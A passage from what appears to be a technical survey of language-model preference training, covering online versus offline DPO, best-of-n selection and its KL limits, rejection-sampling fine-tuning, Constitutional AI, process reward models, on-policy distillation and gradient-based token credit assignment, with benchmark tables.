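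Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, measured how fresh the answers need to be. Working at Meta, they trained Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and copied the latest weights to the text generator every $s$ updates. The offline version copied them only once, before training, so even its pairs came from the model's own starting point. For open-ended requests, a reward model picked the best and worst answer to each prompt. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed competitor:

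| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.2% |
| DPO, new weights every 10 updates | 81.6% |
| DPO, new weights at every update | 83.1% |
| GRPO, new weights at every update | 75.2% |

On a mathematics test, the starting model solved 47.4% of problems, and offline DPO raised this to 53.7%. Every version that generated new answers during training, including GRPO, scored between 57.2% and 58.9%. One of the best copied new weights to the model generating the answers only once every 100 updates.

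Answers therefore have to be recent but need not be perfectly up to date, which agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that light shuffling is harmless. This gives DPO a practical advantage over GRPO, which is sensitive to outdated samples, because the DPO loss makes sense for any pair. However, as Lanchantin and colleagues note, a lower DPO loss does not guarantee a higher expected reward.

### Adoption

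The most prominent adopter of DPO was Meta, whose Llama 3 models have up to 405 billion parameters (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). According to the review *LLMs4All* (2025), Meta also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less computation for large models and performed better. The savings matter a lot at that size. By the figures given earlier for PPO's memory, a value network as large as the policy would have added about 6.5 terabytes. DPO's better performance conflicts with most of the controlled comparisons, but those used models of at most 34 billion parameters, and a developer can tune the cheaper method more thoroughly for the same money.

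Lambert, in the September 2026 edition of the textbook, reports that developers of leading models still use DPO and its relatives extensively, although several studies found that these methods perform slightly worse than reinforcement learning. Developers keep using them because they can try out new data quickly without running a text generator and a reward model at the same time. DPO and reinforcement learning also do different jobs in the same pipeline. Lambert describes preference tuning as mostly a matter of style and subtle tastes that are hard to quantify, while reinforcement learning on checkable answers improves mathematics and code.

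Developers now get these pairs mostly from language models instead of people, as recent open models show. The data for Tülu 3, from November 2024, mixed answers from the model being trained with answers from other models, so that the loss would apply to text the policy might write. Two teams independently chose a cruder method for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, both from 2025. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model wrote every preferred answer, and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote every rejected answer. The theory is that the difference in quality within a pair matters more than which model wrote the answers. This approach fits poorly with Tang and colleagues' results, but it follows the advice in *Unintentional Unalignment* to keep the two answers clearly distinct.

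Some recent pipelines have no DPO stage. DeepSeek-V4's, for example, uses GRPO instead. Lambert expects more developers to move their preference tuning back to reinforcement learning, because they have already had to build the systems for it to train reasoning models.

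## Keeping the best samples and imitating them

Developers can also use ordinary supervised training, which works with single answers instead of the pairs that DPO needs. They let the model write several answers to each prompt, keep the ones that score best, and train the model to imitate them. As with REINFORCE, the scores can come from any source. Lambert describes this method as one of the most widely used but least documented in preference training.

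### Choosing the best of n

The simplest version involves no training. Best-of-n sampling draws $n$ answers from a fixed policy and returns the one with the highest reward.

*WebGPT* (2021) compared picking the best of several samples with PPO, using a version of GPT-3 that searched the web to answer questions. OpenAI first trained the model to imitate human demonstrations, then applied each method with the same reward model. Labellers preferred the answer the reward model scored highest out of 64 to a single answer from the imitation model 68% of the time. They preferred the PPO model's answer to the imitation model's 58% of the time, and combining the two methods added little.

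The best-of-64 system used more compute per question than the PPO model, because it wrote 64 answers instead of one. It could also visit more websites across its attempts, and the reward model could score the results in hindsight. The team also noted that the reward model was trained mainly on answers from imitation and best-of-n policies, so it may have been less reliable on the PPO model's answers.

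### How far selection can move a policy

Selection shifts the distribution of answers, and the KL divergence gives the size of the shift in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Suppose that no two answers have the same score and that each individual answer is very unlikely. Give every answer a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, equal to the probability that a fresh answer from the original policy would score lower. The ranks of the policy's own answers are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The highest of $n$ such ranks has density $nu^{n-1}$, so the divergence is

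$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Many papers used this formula as if it were exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. They also proved that the selected answer outscores a single ordinary answer at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time:

| Samples per prompt | Largest shift in nats | Highest win rate |
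|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.2 | 98% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.998% |

The true shift can be much smaller. If a model has only two possible answers and they are equally likely, selection can at most make the better one certain, which is a shift of $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, however many samples the program draws. Similarly, if a grader only passes or fails answers and a share $p$ of them pass, the shift cannot exceed $-\log p$, which is 2.3 nats when one answer in ten passes.

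The main limitation is the number of samples required, as the last row of the table shows. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization typically moved policies about 10 nats before the true quality of the answers began to fall. Reaching that distance by selection would take roughly 60,000 samples per prompt.

Repeated rounds need far fewer samples than a single round with the same effect. Suppose a model learns to imitate its own best-of-16 answers perfectly. The best of 16 answers from the new model then has the same distribution as the best of $16 \times 16 = 256$ answers from the original. After four rounds, the model matches the original's best of 65,536, although each round took only 16 samples per prompt. Real imitation is imperfect, so actual gains are smaller, but the calculation shows why developers who want large changes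 use repeated rounds or policy gradients.

Larger shifts also bring diminishing returns. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies a simplified model in which the true rewards of answers follow a bell curve with spread $\sigma$. A shift of $K$ nats can raise the average true reward by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Going from 16 samples to 64 raises this limit by about a third, and going from 64 to 60,000 raises it by only 78%. A second limit on the gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of people, the results closely matched the predicted pattern.

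Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning shifted the model further, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-n did for the same improvement. It also shifted the model further before the model began to exploit the reward model's errors.

### Training on the winners

Best-of-n makes every request $n$ times as expensive. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning moves that cost into training:

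1. The current model writes several answers to each prompt in a batch.
2. A grader scores them.
3. The program keeps the best answer to each prompt, or every answer that passes.
4. The developers fine-tune the model on the kept answers with the ordinary supervised loss.
5. The new model writes the next batch of answers.

Researchers often call this loop expert iteration, after a 2017 method in which a network learned a board game by imitating a slower tree search. In each round of a typical setup from *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), the model writes 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts and learns from 2,048 of the 65,536 answers.

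The rule for selecting answers affects which prompts remain in the training data. In Lambert's example, which has five prompts and four answers to each, the five highest-scoring answers overall include two to one prompt and none to another. Selecting by overall score therefore favours prompts that already get high scores, while selecting the best answer to each prompt keeps all five prompts. Lambert also recommends a control run that trains on randomly chosen answers. If the selected answers don't produce a better model than the random ones, the reward model isn't helping.

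STaR (2022) applied the idea to reasoning. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model wrote one solution to each problem, always choosing the most likely token, and trained on its own reasoning. For difficult problems, the developers put the correct answer in the prompt and asked for reasoning that led to it. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) places ReST and ReST-EM (both 2023) in the same family. According to *B-STaR* (2024), STaR and ReST-EM sample from the latest model but restart training from scratch in every round, while later variants continue from the previous round's weights.

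*RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) proposed the loop as a replacement for PPO in alignment. The main practical argument was that sampling, scoring and training can run one after another, so only one model has to be in memory at a time. By the earlier figures for 7-billion-parameter models, the most demanding step needs about 112 GB, compared with 252 GB for PPO. The loop can also include a KL penalty, subtracted from each answer's reward before ranking. It depends less than PPO on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every score leaves the ranking unchanged.

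Meta used the loop on a larger scale for the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023). The first four RLHF versions used only rejection sampling, and later versions added PPO after it. Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated samples, and the smaller models learned from its best answers.

At first, each version trained only on answers from the version before it. Overall quality rose, but the third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier rounds to the training data and reported, without giving figures, that this fixed the problem. Meta also had to keep adjusting the sampling temperature. For an RLHF-trained model choosing among 10 to 100 answers, the best value was between 1.2 and 1.3, which spreads probability more widely than the normal temperature of 1.

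### The same update as REINFORCE

Imitating accepted answers looks like a way to avoid reinforcement learning, but with pass-or-fail rewards it can be exactly the same update. Suppose the current policy writes $M$ answers to a prompt, each answer gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0, and $V$ is the set of answers with a reward of 1. Without a baseline, the REINFORCE estimate is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} r_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{y \in V} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

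The zeros remove the rejected answers, and the ones leave the accepted answers unchanged. The right-hand side is the update for supervised fine-tuning on the accepted answers, so the two methods move every weight in the same direction. This holds if the program samples again after each step.

In practice there are two differences. First, supervised training usually divides by the number of accepted answers instead of by $M$. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that this changes the objective. If $p$ is the probability of a correct answer to a prompt, REINFORCE follows the gradient of $p$. Averaging over the accepted answers gives

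$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big|\, y \text{ correct}\big] = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{p} = \nabla_\theta \log p$$

so the method follows the gradient of $\log p$, at least when $M$ is large enough that some answer is almost always correct. Hard prompts then count for more. GRPO's division by the standard deviation has a related effect, and corresponds approximately to the objective $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. The table shows how strongly each method weights the gradient of $p$:

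| Probability of a correct answer | REINFORCE | Average over accepted answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these scalings to plain $p$. A sufficiently flexible policy has the same optimum under all of them, which is to answer every prompt correctly.

Second, developers often take many steps on one batch, so the answers no longer come from the current policy. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) shows that the target of this training is the starting model's distribution restricted to correct answers. Suppose the starting model gives two correct solutions probabilities of 0.06 and 0.04 and is otherwise wrong. With unlimited samples and perfect training, their probabilities become 0.60 and 0.40, which keeps their ratio the same. Further rounds change nothing because every answer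 is already correct. Real runs have only a few accepted answers per prompt, so they can lose solutions that did not appear in the batch.

### What the rejected answers contribute

REINFORCE is correct on average without a baseline, so ignoring the rejected answers doesn't bias the estimate, but it does make it noisier. In the earlier example, with a reward of 1 for token A and 0 for token B, drawing B gives an estimate of zero. With the mean reward as baseline, drawing B gives 0.36 instead, and using the failures this way cuts the variance from 0.038 to 0.010.

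Easy prompts are another problem because, if every answer is correct, the program trains on all of them. This amounts to the constant reward that Choshen and colleagues tested in translation.

Ignoring failures does make training more stable. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* explains that the objective then has an upper limit, because a log-probability can't rise above zero. When training also lowers the probability of stored wrong answers, there is no such limit, because a log-probability can fall indefinitely. Repeated steps on a wrong answer can then keep changing the model long after the answer's probability has become negligible.

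Ahmadian and colleagues found that leave-one-out REINFORCE, which learns from every sample, beat RAFT on all their datasets and models. Xiong and colleagues later found a much smaller difference in mathematics. They trained two models on problems with checkable answers, with 1,024 prompts per round and four answers to each. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters |
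|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT with PPO's ratio and clipping | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT's original disadvantage came mostly from reusing each batch for several steps without correcting for changes in the policy. Adding PPO's correction to RAFT reduced GRPO's lead to 0.2 points on one model and 0.8 on the other, even though RAFT still learned only from correct answers. REINFORCE is not equivalent to RAFT in this table because wrong answers had a reward of −1 instead of 0.

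The training curves show a clearer drawback. The corrected version of RAFT learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 rounds, but its answers quickly became less varied. Its progress then slowed, and GRPO overtook it. Letting the probability of successful tokens rise by up to 28% per batch instead of 20% kept the Llama model's answers more varied and improved the later results.

Xiong and colleagues argue that GRPO outperforms plain REINFORCE mainly because it ignores prompts that the model got wrong every time. Removing these prompts from REINFORCE helped considerably. When every response to a prompt receives a reward of −1, training makes all of them less likely without indicating what to write instead. But the explanation is incomplete, because subtracting each prompt's mean reward also cancels the effect of these prompts, and the run that did so showed no improvement in reward.

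### Preparing a model for reinforcement learning

Some recent developers use rejection sampling before or between rounds of reinforcement learning. *EvolveSearch* (2025) uses it between rounds to train a model that answers questions with a search tool. After a round of reinforcement learning, the program discards rollouts with low rewards and, for each question, keeps the remaining rollout with the most tool calls. It then fine-tunes the base model on the rollouts with the most tool calls from the current and previous rounds, and the next round of reinforcement learning starts from the fine-tuned model.

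*EmbodiedMind* (2026), a training method for embodied tasks, selects prompts as well as answers. The base model attempts each task several times at a raised temperature. The training set includes the tasks it solves only sometimes and a limited share of those it always solves, but leaves out those it never solves. The model's attempts at the excluded tasks contain no correct answer to imitate. Davis and Recht point out that policy-gradient methods can't make progress on such tasks either, unless the developers can supply a correct answer.

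### Rewriting an answer instead of selecting one

A model can sometimes revise an answer into a better one than it would usually write at the first attempt. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used this ability to train models at Anthropic to avoid harmful answers without any human labels for harmfulness. Human guidance came from 16 short principles and a few worked examples.

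In the supervised stage, a model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke harmful behaviour. The program then prompts it to criticize its answer according to one of the principles and to rewrite the answer accordingly. In the paper's example, a user wants to break into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. In its critique, the model writes that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal, and in its revised answer it advises against breaking in. The program repeats the process four times per prompt with randomly chosen principles.

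Finally, the developers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the original harmful prompts paired with the revisions. People wrote 42,496 of these 182,831 prompts, and a model wrote the rest. To preserve helpfulness, the developers also trained it on ordinary answers to 135,296 harmless requests.

The critique and the revision both consist of sampled tokens, so no gradient can pass back through them to the first answer. Training doesn't need that gradient, because the revision serves as fixed target text for the usual supervised loss. The critique affects the weights only by changing what the revision says. A written objection can therefore guide training without anyone turning it into a number.

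Rewriting can also reach answers that selection would miss. If a model gives a good answer to the original prompt once in a million attempts, best-of-n needs about a million samples to find it. A model that can correct the fault when asked may need only one revision. However, the program did not filter the revisions before training on them, so the model would also have learned from bad ones.

A preference model trained on human comparisons rated the answers less harmful after each revision, but also less helpful. The first revision removed most of the harmful content. In conversations with crowdworkers, the fine-tuned model was less harmful than the original helpful model, but more harmful than a model trained with RLHF to be both helpful and harmless. It was less helpful than either.

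The critiques contributed less than the method's description suggests. Small models' revisions scored better when a critique came first, but large models did about as well when asked directly for a revision. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or exaggerated critiques, though its revisions were still generally less harmful than its original answers. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

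This stage mainly served to prepare the model for reinforcement learning by making acceptable answers common enough to reinforce. In the second stage, a model compared pairs of answers according to the principles. The developers trained a preference model on these comparisons and on human comparisons of helpfulness, and used it to supply the reward. The resulting policy was significantly less harmful than the supervised model and almost never evasive.

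## Feedback finer than one score per answer

A critique of the kind used in Constitutional AI can identify exactly what is wrong with an answer, but the reinforcement learning stage that follows reduces the assessment to a single number. GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in an answer, so the tokens that made no difference add noise to the update. PPO's value network is meant to supply the missing detail, but in the experiments of Ahmadian and colleagues its errors hurt training more than the detail helped. Developers can also get finer feedback from people, a stronger model or the reward model's gradient.

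### Judging each step of a solution

Process supervision trains a reward model on judgements of each step in a solution, not only its final answer. The best-known test is *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2023. Labellers read a model's solutions to competition mathematics problems and marked each step as correct, incorrect or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. They produced about 800,000 labels for 75,000 solutions.

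The team then used the process reward model to choose among 1,860 solutions to each test problem. The chosen solution was correct 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, so the team repeated the comparison on a smaller scale with matched data, and step labels still did better. But neither experiment trained the policy, and a reward model that works well for choosing among finished solutions may still have errors that a policy would learn to exploit.

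DeepSeek's paper on R1 lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. The developers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was right. Models did not label steps well enough, and human labeling would not scale. The developers also expected the policy to exploit any neural process reward model, and retraining that model would take more computation and complicate the system. They still considered such models useful for reranking answers. For R1-Zero, a program that checked the final answer avoided all these problems, but it gave only one coarse score per rollout.

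In *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't*, Zheng, Su and colleagues (2026) grade correct rollouts more finely by using the expert solutions that many mathematics datasets already include for each problem. They compute a short gradient vector at the policy's output layer for each correct rollout and for the expert's solution, then give a bonus to rollouts whose vectors point in a similar direction to the expert's. The method adds less than 9% to training time and outperformed GRPO on competition mathematics with models of 4 and 8 billion parameters.

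The bonus rewards using the expert's method as well as reasoning well. On six problems, correct rollouts that used the expert's method had an average similarity of 0.45, while those that used another method averaged 0.13. Zheng and colleagues prove that the bonus never lowers the reward of a correct answer, but GRPO uses only rewards relative to the group. If every answer in a group is correct and half of them receive the bonus, the other half get a negative advantage, and training makes those valid solutions less likely.

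### Reward models that can score half an answer

An ordinary reward model produces a score at every token, but its training uses only the last one. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) tested how well the earlier scores identify the better of two answers. Seven reward models picked the better answer 84% to 94% of the time when they scored complete answers, but only 48% to 60% of the time, which is close to guessing, when Nikulkov used their scores from halfway through each answer.

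Nikulkov, who works at Meta, added two penalties to the usual loss. If $r_k$ is the output after token $k$ and $r_K$ is the final score, the penalties are

$$\sum_{k<K} \big(r_k - \mathrm{sg}(r_K)\big)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{k<K} \big(r_k - \mathrm{sg}(r_{k+1})\big)^2$$

where "sg" again means that the quantity counts as a constant. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is the mean, so both penalties push $r_k$ towards the expected final score given the text so far. A value network learns to predict the same thing. Accuracy at the halfway point rose to between 58% and 89%, with the best results in the largest models, and accuracy on complete answers hardly changed.

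The difference $r_k - r_{k-1}$ then measures how much token $k$ changed the prediction. In one example, a model listed the Fibonacci sequence but wrote 10 instead of 8. The new reward model's output dropped sharply at the 10 and partly recovered as correct numbers followed, while the ordinary reward model's output fluctuated throughout.

Reward models trained with the DPO loss also give every token a score, because an answer's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens. Their accuracy was 74% to 80% on half-finished answers and only 78% to 84% on complete ones.

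In PPO, Nikulkov's model can act as both the reward model and the value network, which cut peak memory by 27% and the time per step by 19% with no loss in policy quality. The method doesn't fully replace step labels. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a mathematical solution, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 44.9, while a model trained on step labels scored 78.3. That model was also larger, at 72 billion parameters, so the labels may account for only part of the gap.

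### A teacher that grades every token

A stronger language model can grade every token without any labels. In on-policy distillation, which DeepSeek used to merge its specialist models, the student writes an answer and the teacher reads it. The teacher generates nothing. It computes, at each position, how likely it would have been to write each possible next token. The loss at position $t$ is the KL divergence from the student's distribution to the teacher's:

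$$D_t = \sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_T(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_T$ is the teacher, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) derives the gradient with the identity behind REINFORCE. The student's probability inside the logarithm contributes nothing on average, as in the KL penalty, which leaves

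$$-\nabla_\theta D_t = \mathbb{E}_{y_t \sim \pi_\theta}\big[A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big], \qquad A_t = \log \frac{\pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

This is a policy gradient in which each token has its own advantage. If the student writes "all" with a probability of 0.44 and the teacher gives it 0.60, the advantage is 0.31. If the student writes "the" with a probability of 0.33 and the teacher gives it 0.03, the advantage is −2.4. The advantage is zero where the two models agree, so the hundred irrelevant tokens in the earlier example would add no noise if the teacher gave them the same probabilities as the student.

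Once the text before position $t$ is fixed, $D_t$ is a differentiable function of the student's logits, so sampling does not prevent a program from computing the exact gradient by backpropagating through the whole sum. According to *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026), most developers nevertheless estimate the gradient from the one token that the student sampled, because the full sum uses a lot of resources. Some sum over only the student's most likely tokens. *Muted Distillation* (2026) cites memory as the reason for using the sampled token. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and an answer of 10,000 tokens, one set of logits at 2 bytes each takes 3 GB, and training needs several such sets for every answer in the batch.

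The loss also ignores how a token affects what the student writes later. If a token causes an error ten words later, the loss penalizes that token only if the teacher already gave it a low probability. Including the loss terms from later tokens would be more correct mathematically but noisier, much like raising $\lambda$ in PPO. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that including them did not improve performance.

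The post illustrates the grading with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero because the ice cubes melt, but the student treated the question as arithmetic. The teacher gave low probabilities to the tokens that began the misguided lines of reasoning. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, which was predictable given everything before it.

### What distillation costs

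The strongest evidence for savings comes from Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Its developers first trained an 8-billion-parameter student to imitate stronger models' answers, then continued with either reinforcement learning or on-policy distillation. AIME is a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
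| Imitation only | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results with a tenth of the computation. But someone first had to train the teacher, probably with a lot of reinforcement learning, so distillation saves the most computation for a developer who makes several small models from one large one.

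Thinking Machines repeated the distillation with its own software and raised a student's score on AIME 2024 from 60% to 70% in about 150 updates. The company calculated that this took 9 to 30 times less computation than further imitation of a teacher's answers, depending on whether one counts the computation used to generate those answers. However, it didn't run the imitation to the end, and extrapolated from a trend that reaching 70% would take about 2 million prompts. It didn't run reinforcement learning either. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) cites this work as independent confirmation that distillation takes less computation than reinforcement learning. The work does confirm that distillation takes little computation, but the tenfold ratio still comes from Alibaba's own comparison.

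Distillation is appealing partly because it is convenient. Reinforcement learning programs with a KL penalty already compare the policy's token probabilities with a reference model's, so developers can set up distillation by replacing the reference model with the teacher. They can also grade unfinished answers, which saves generation time. In an early experiment on a single machine with eight processors, LMSYS (2026) used distillation without any task reward to teach a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to reason more briefly, like its teacher, and the student maintained its performance.

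### Where the teacher's grades mislead

A student can achieve a low KL divergence only by writing what the teacher would probably write, so Thinking Machines calls this reward "unhackable". However, the reward doesn't protect against the teacher's own errors, which a perfect student would also make.

The teacher may also be less reliable on the student's text than on its own. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that a capable teacher can give misleading guidance after a student's mistake, because it must continue an argument it would never have started. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) finds that the quality of the supervision declines over the course of the student's answer. The grades are therefore least reliable late in long answers, where a student most needs help recovering from errors.

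A further weakness comes from grading only the sampled token. Suppose the student gives three tokens probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and the teacher gives the third a high probability. The student will usually sample the first token, which gets a negative advantage. The update lowers that token's logit and raises the other two in proportion to their current probabilities, so the second token's logit rises 29 times as much as the third's. The student learns to avoid the first token, but not to write the third instead. Choshen and colleagues found the same difficulty in translation, where REINFORCE rarely promoted good words that the model ranked low.

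Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation*, train the student directly on the teacher's most likely tokens wherever the sampled token's advantage is zero or negative. This restores the information about alternative tokens that is missing at those positions. They agree that on-policy distillation often beats standard reinforcement learning, despite its weaknesses.

The most obvious limitation of distillation is that it needs a teacher better than the student. Song and Zheng describe self-distillation as one way around this. The teacher is a copy of the student that can also see a worked solution or feedback on an earlier attempt. This extra information improves the teacher's predictions, and the student learns to match them without seeing it. The strongest available teacher isn't always the best one. In pretraining experiments, improving the teacher helped a student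 of fixed size and training budget only up to a point, and then made the student worse.

### Token weights from the reward model's gradient

Nel's GRADE sent the reward model's gradient back through the whole generation process, which was resource-intensive and unstable. A more cautious approach keeps the policy-gradient update and uses the reward model's gradient only to weight each token.

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, estimate how much the reward would change if a neutral padding token replaced each token of the answer. Testing every replacement would require one run of the reward model per token. Their method, P2T, instead approximates the change for token $i$ by

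$$I_i \approx \nabla_{e_i} R \cdot (e_i - e_{\text{pad}})$$

where $e_i$ is the token's embedding. A single backward pass supplies the gradients for all tokens. P2T then divides the reward for each reasoning step among its tokens in proportion to the size of $I_i$, ignoring the sign.

Adding P2T to GRPO raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on AIME 2024 from 28.8% to 40.3%. Plain GRPO used only the correctness of the final answer, whereas the P2T version also used step scores from a process reward model, so the gain combines the effects of adding step scores and dividing them among tokens.

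Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, argue that a token's weight should depend on more than its importance. GRPO can only make the sampled token more or less likely, so the weight should reflect whether that particular change would raise the reward. Their method, DATC, estimates this.

First, it connects the reward model to the policy's logits with the straight-through estimator. Let $p_t$ be the policy's probabilities at position $t$, $W$ the reward model's table of embeddings and $e_t$ the embedding of the sampled token. The input to the reward model is

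$$\tilde e_t = W^\top p_t + \mathrm{sg}\big(e_t - W^\top p_t\big)$$

The reward model therefore scores the real answer, but the gradient can reach the probabilities. For every candidate token $b$, the product $s_t(b) = \nabla_{e_t} R \cdot W_b$ estimates how strongly moving towards that token would raise the reward. The slope of the reward with respect to the logit of $b$ is then

$$g_t(b) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, p_t(b)\Big(s_t(b) - \sum_c p_t(c)\, s_t(c)\Big)$$

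where $\sigma$ is the spread of rewards in the group, with a minimum value to keep the result from becoming too large.

Second, DATC compares this slope with the direction in which GRPO moves the logits. Raising the log-probability of the sampled token $y_t$ moves the logit of $b$ in proportion to $k_t(b)$, which is $1 - p_t(b)$ for the sampled token and $-p_t(b)$ for every other. The credit for the position is

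$$d_t = \sum_b g_t(b)\, k_t(b)$$

Suppose there are two tokens, A with probability 0.60 and B with probability 0.40. Suppose also that $s_t$ is 1 for A and 0 for B, and that $\sigma = 1$. The slopes are 0.24 for A and −0.24 for B. If the policy samples A, $k_t$ is 0.40 for A and −0.40 for B, and the credit is 0.19. If it samples B, the credit is −0.29, because making B more likely would lower the estimated reward.

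Third, DATC turns the credits into weights. For an answer with $T$ tokens and an advantage of $A_i$, the weight of token $t$ is

$$w_t = T\,\frac{e^{A_i d_t/\tau}}{\sum_u e^{A_i d_u/\tau}}$$

and GRPO uses $A_i w_t$ as the token's advantage. The weights average 1. If $A_i d_t/\tau$ is 1, 0 and −1 for the three tokens of a short answer, their weights are 2.00, 0.73 and 0.27. In a good answer, tokens with high credit get more reinforcement, and in a bad one, tokens with low credit get more of the blame. DATC rescales the credits within each answer and adjusts $\tau$ to keep the weights between 0.25 and 4.

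The reward still determines whether training makes an answer more or less likely, so the bias of the straight-through estimator cannot make training suppress a token it would otherwise reinforce. The bias can still give some tokens too much weight and others too little. The reweighted update is also no longer an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected reward, because a token's weight depends on which token the policy sampled.

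### What DATC achieved

Hu and colleagues compared DATC with GRPO on 2,000 general prompts, with eight answers to each. They used Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. For each, they started once from the pretrained model, after brief supervised fine-tuning, and once from the developer's own instruction-tuned version. Arena-Hard, like AlpacaEval, measures win rates against a fixed competitor, but on harder prompts. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations over three runs:

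| Starting model | AlpacaEval, GRPO | AlpacaEval, DATC | Arena-Hard, GRPO | Arena-Hard, DATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, pretrained | 37.4% | 49.6 ± 1.1% | 28.5% | 39.3 ± 1.8% |
| Qwen3, instruction-tuned | 72.8% | 73.7 ± 1.6% | 73.6% | 74.9 ± 1.4% |
| Llama 3.1, pretrained | 9.7% | 12.6 ± 0.9% | 2.8% | 5.1 ± 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1, instruction-tuned | 21.6% | 27.1 ± 1.3% | 8.4% | 9.4 ± 0.6% |

The improvement for the pretrained Qwen3 model is large, and seven human evaluators confirmed it. They compared four methods' answers to 120 prompts, and DATC's answer won on 65% of the prompts and GRPO's on 17%. For the instruction-tuned Qwen3 model, the gains are no larger than the variation between runs. Hu and colleagues don't report this variation for GRPO, so the smaller differences are harder to judge. DATC may mainly help a model learn basic good behaviour faster, and may help less if the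 model already has it.

The controls show that the gradient carries information about individual tokens. When the team shuffled the weights among the tokens of each answer, the pretrained Qwen3 model's AlpacaEval score fell to 32.6%, below plain GRPO. P2T scored 36.4% with the same reward model, about the same as GRPO. This suggests that much of P2T's gain in mathematics came from the step scores.

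In another control, the team kept the sizes of the two vectors in the formula for $d_t$ but removed the angle between them. The score dropped to 1.5%, lower than before reinforcement learning, even though the weights stayed between 0.25 and 4. Limiting the weights is therefore not enough to prevent a bad signal from harming the model.

DATC needed only 5.7% to 9.1% more processor time than GRPO. It runs one backward pass through the reward model for each finished answer and never differentiates through generation. Like GRADE, it needs a neural reward model with the same vocabulary as the policy.

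### Steering an answer while the model writes it

A developer can also use the gradient to change a single answer without changing the model's weights. An early example is PPLM (Plug and Play Language Models), which Dathathri and colleagues introduced in 2019. They attached a small classifier to GPT-2's internal activations to control the topic or sentiment of its text. Before each token, the program used the gradient to adjust the stored activations to raise the classifier's score, then sampled the token from the altered predictions.

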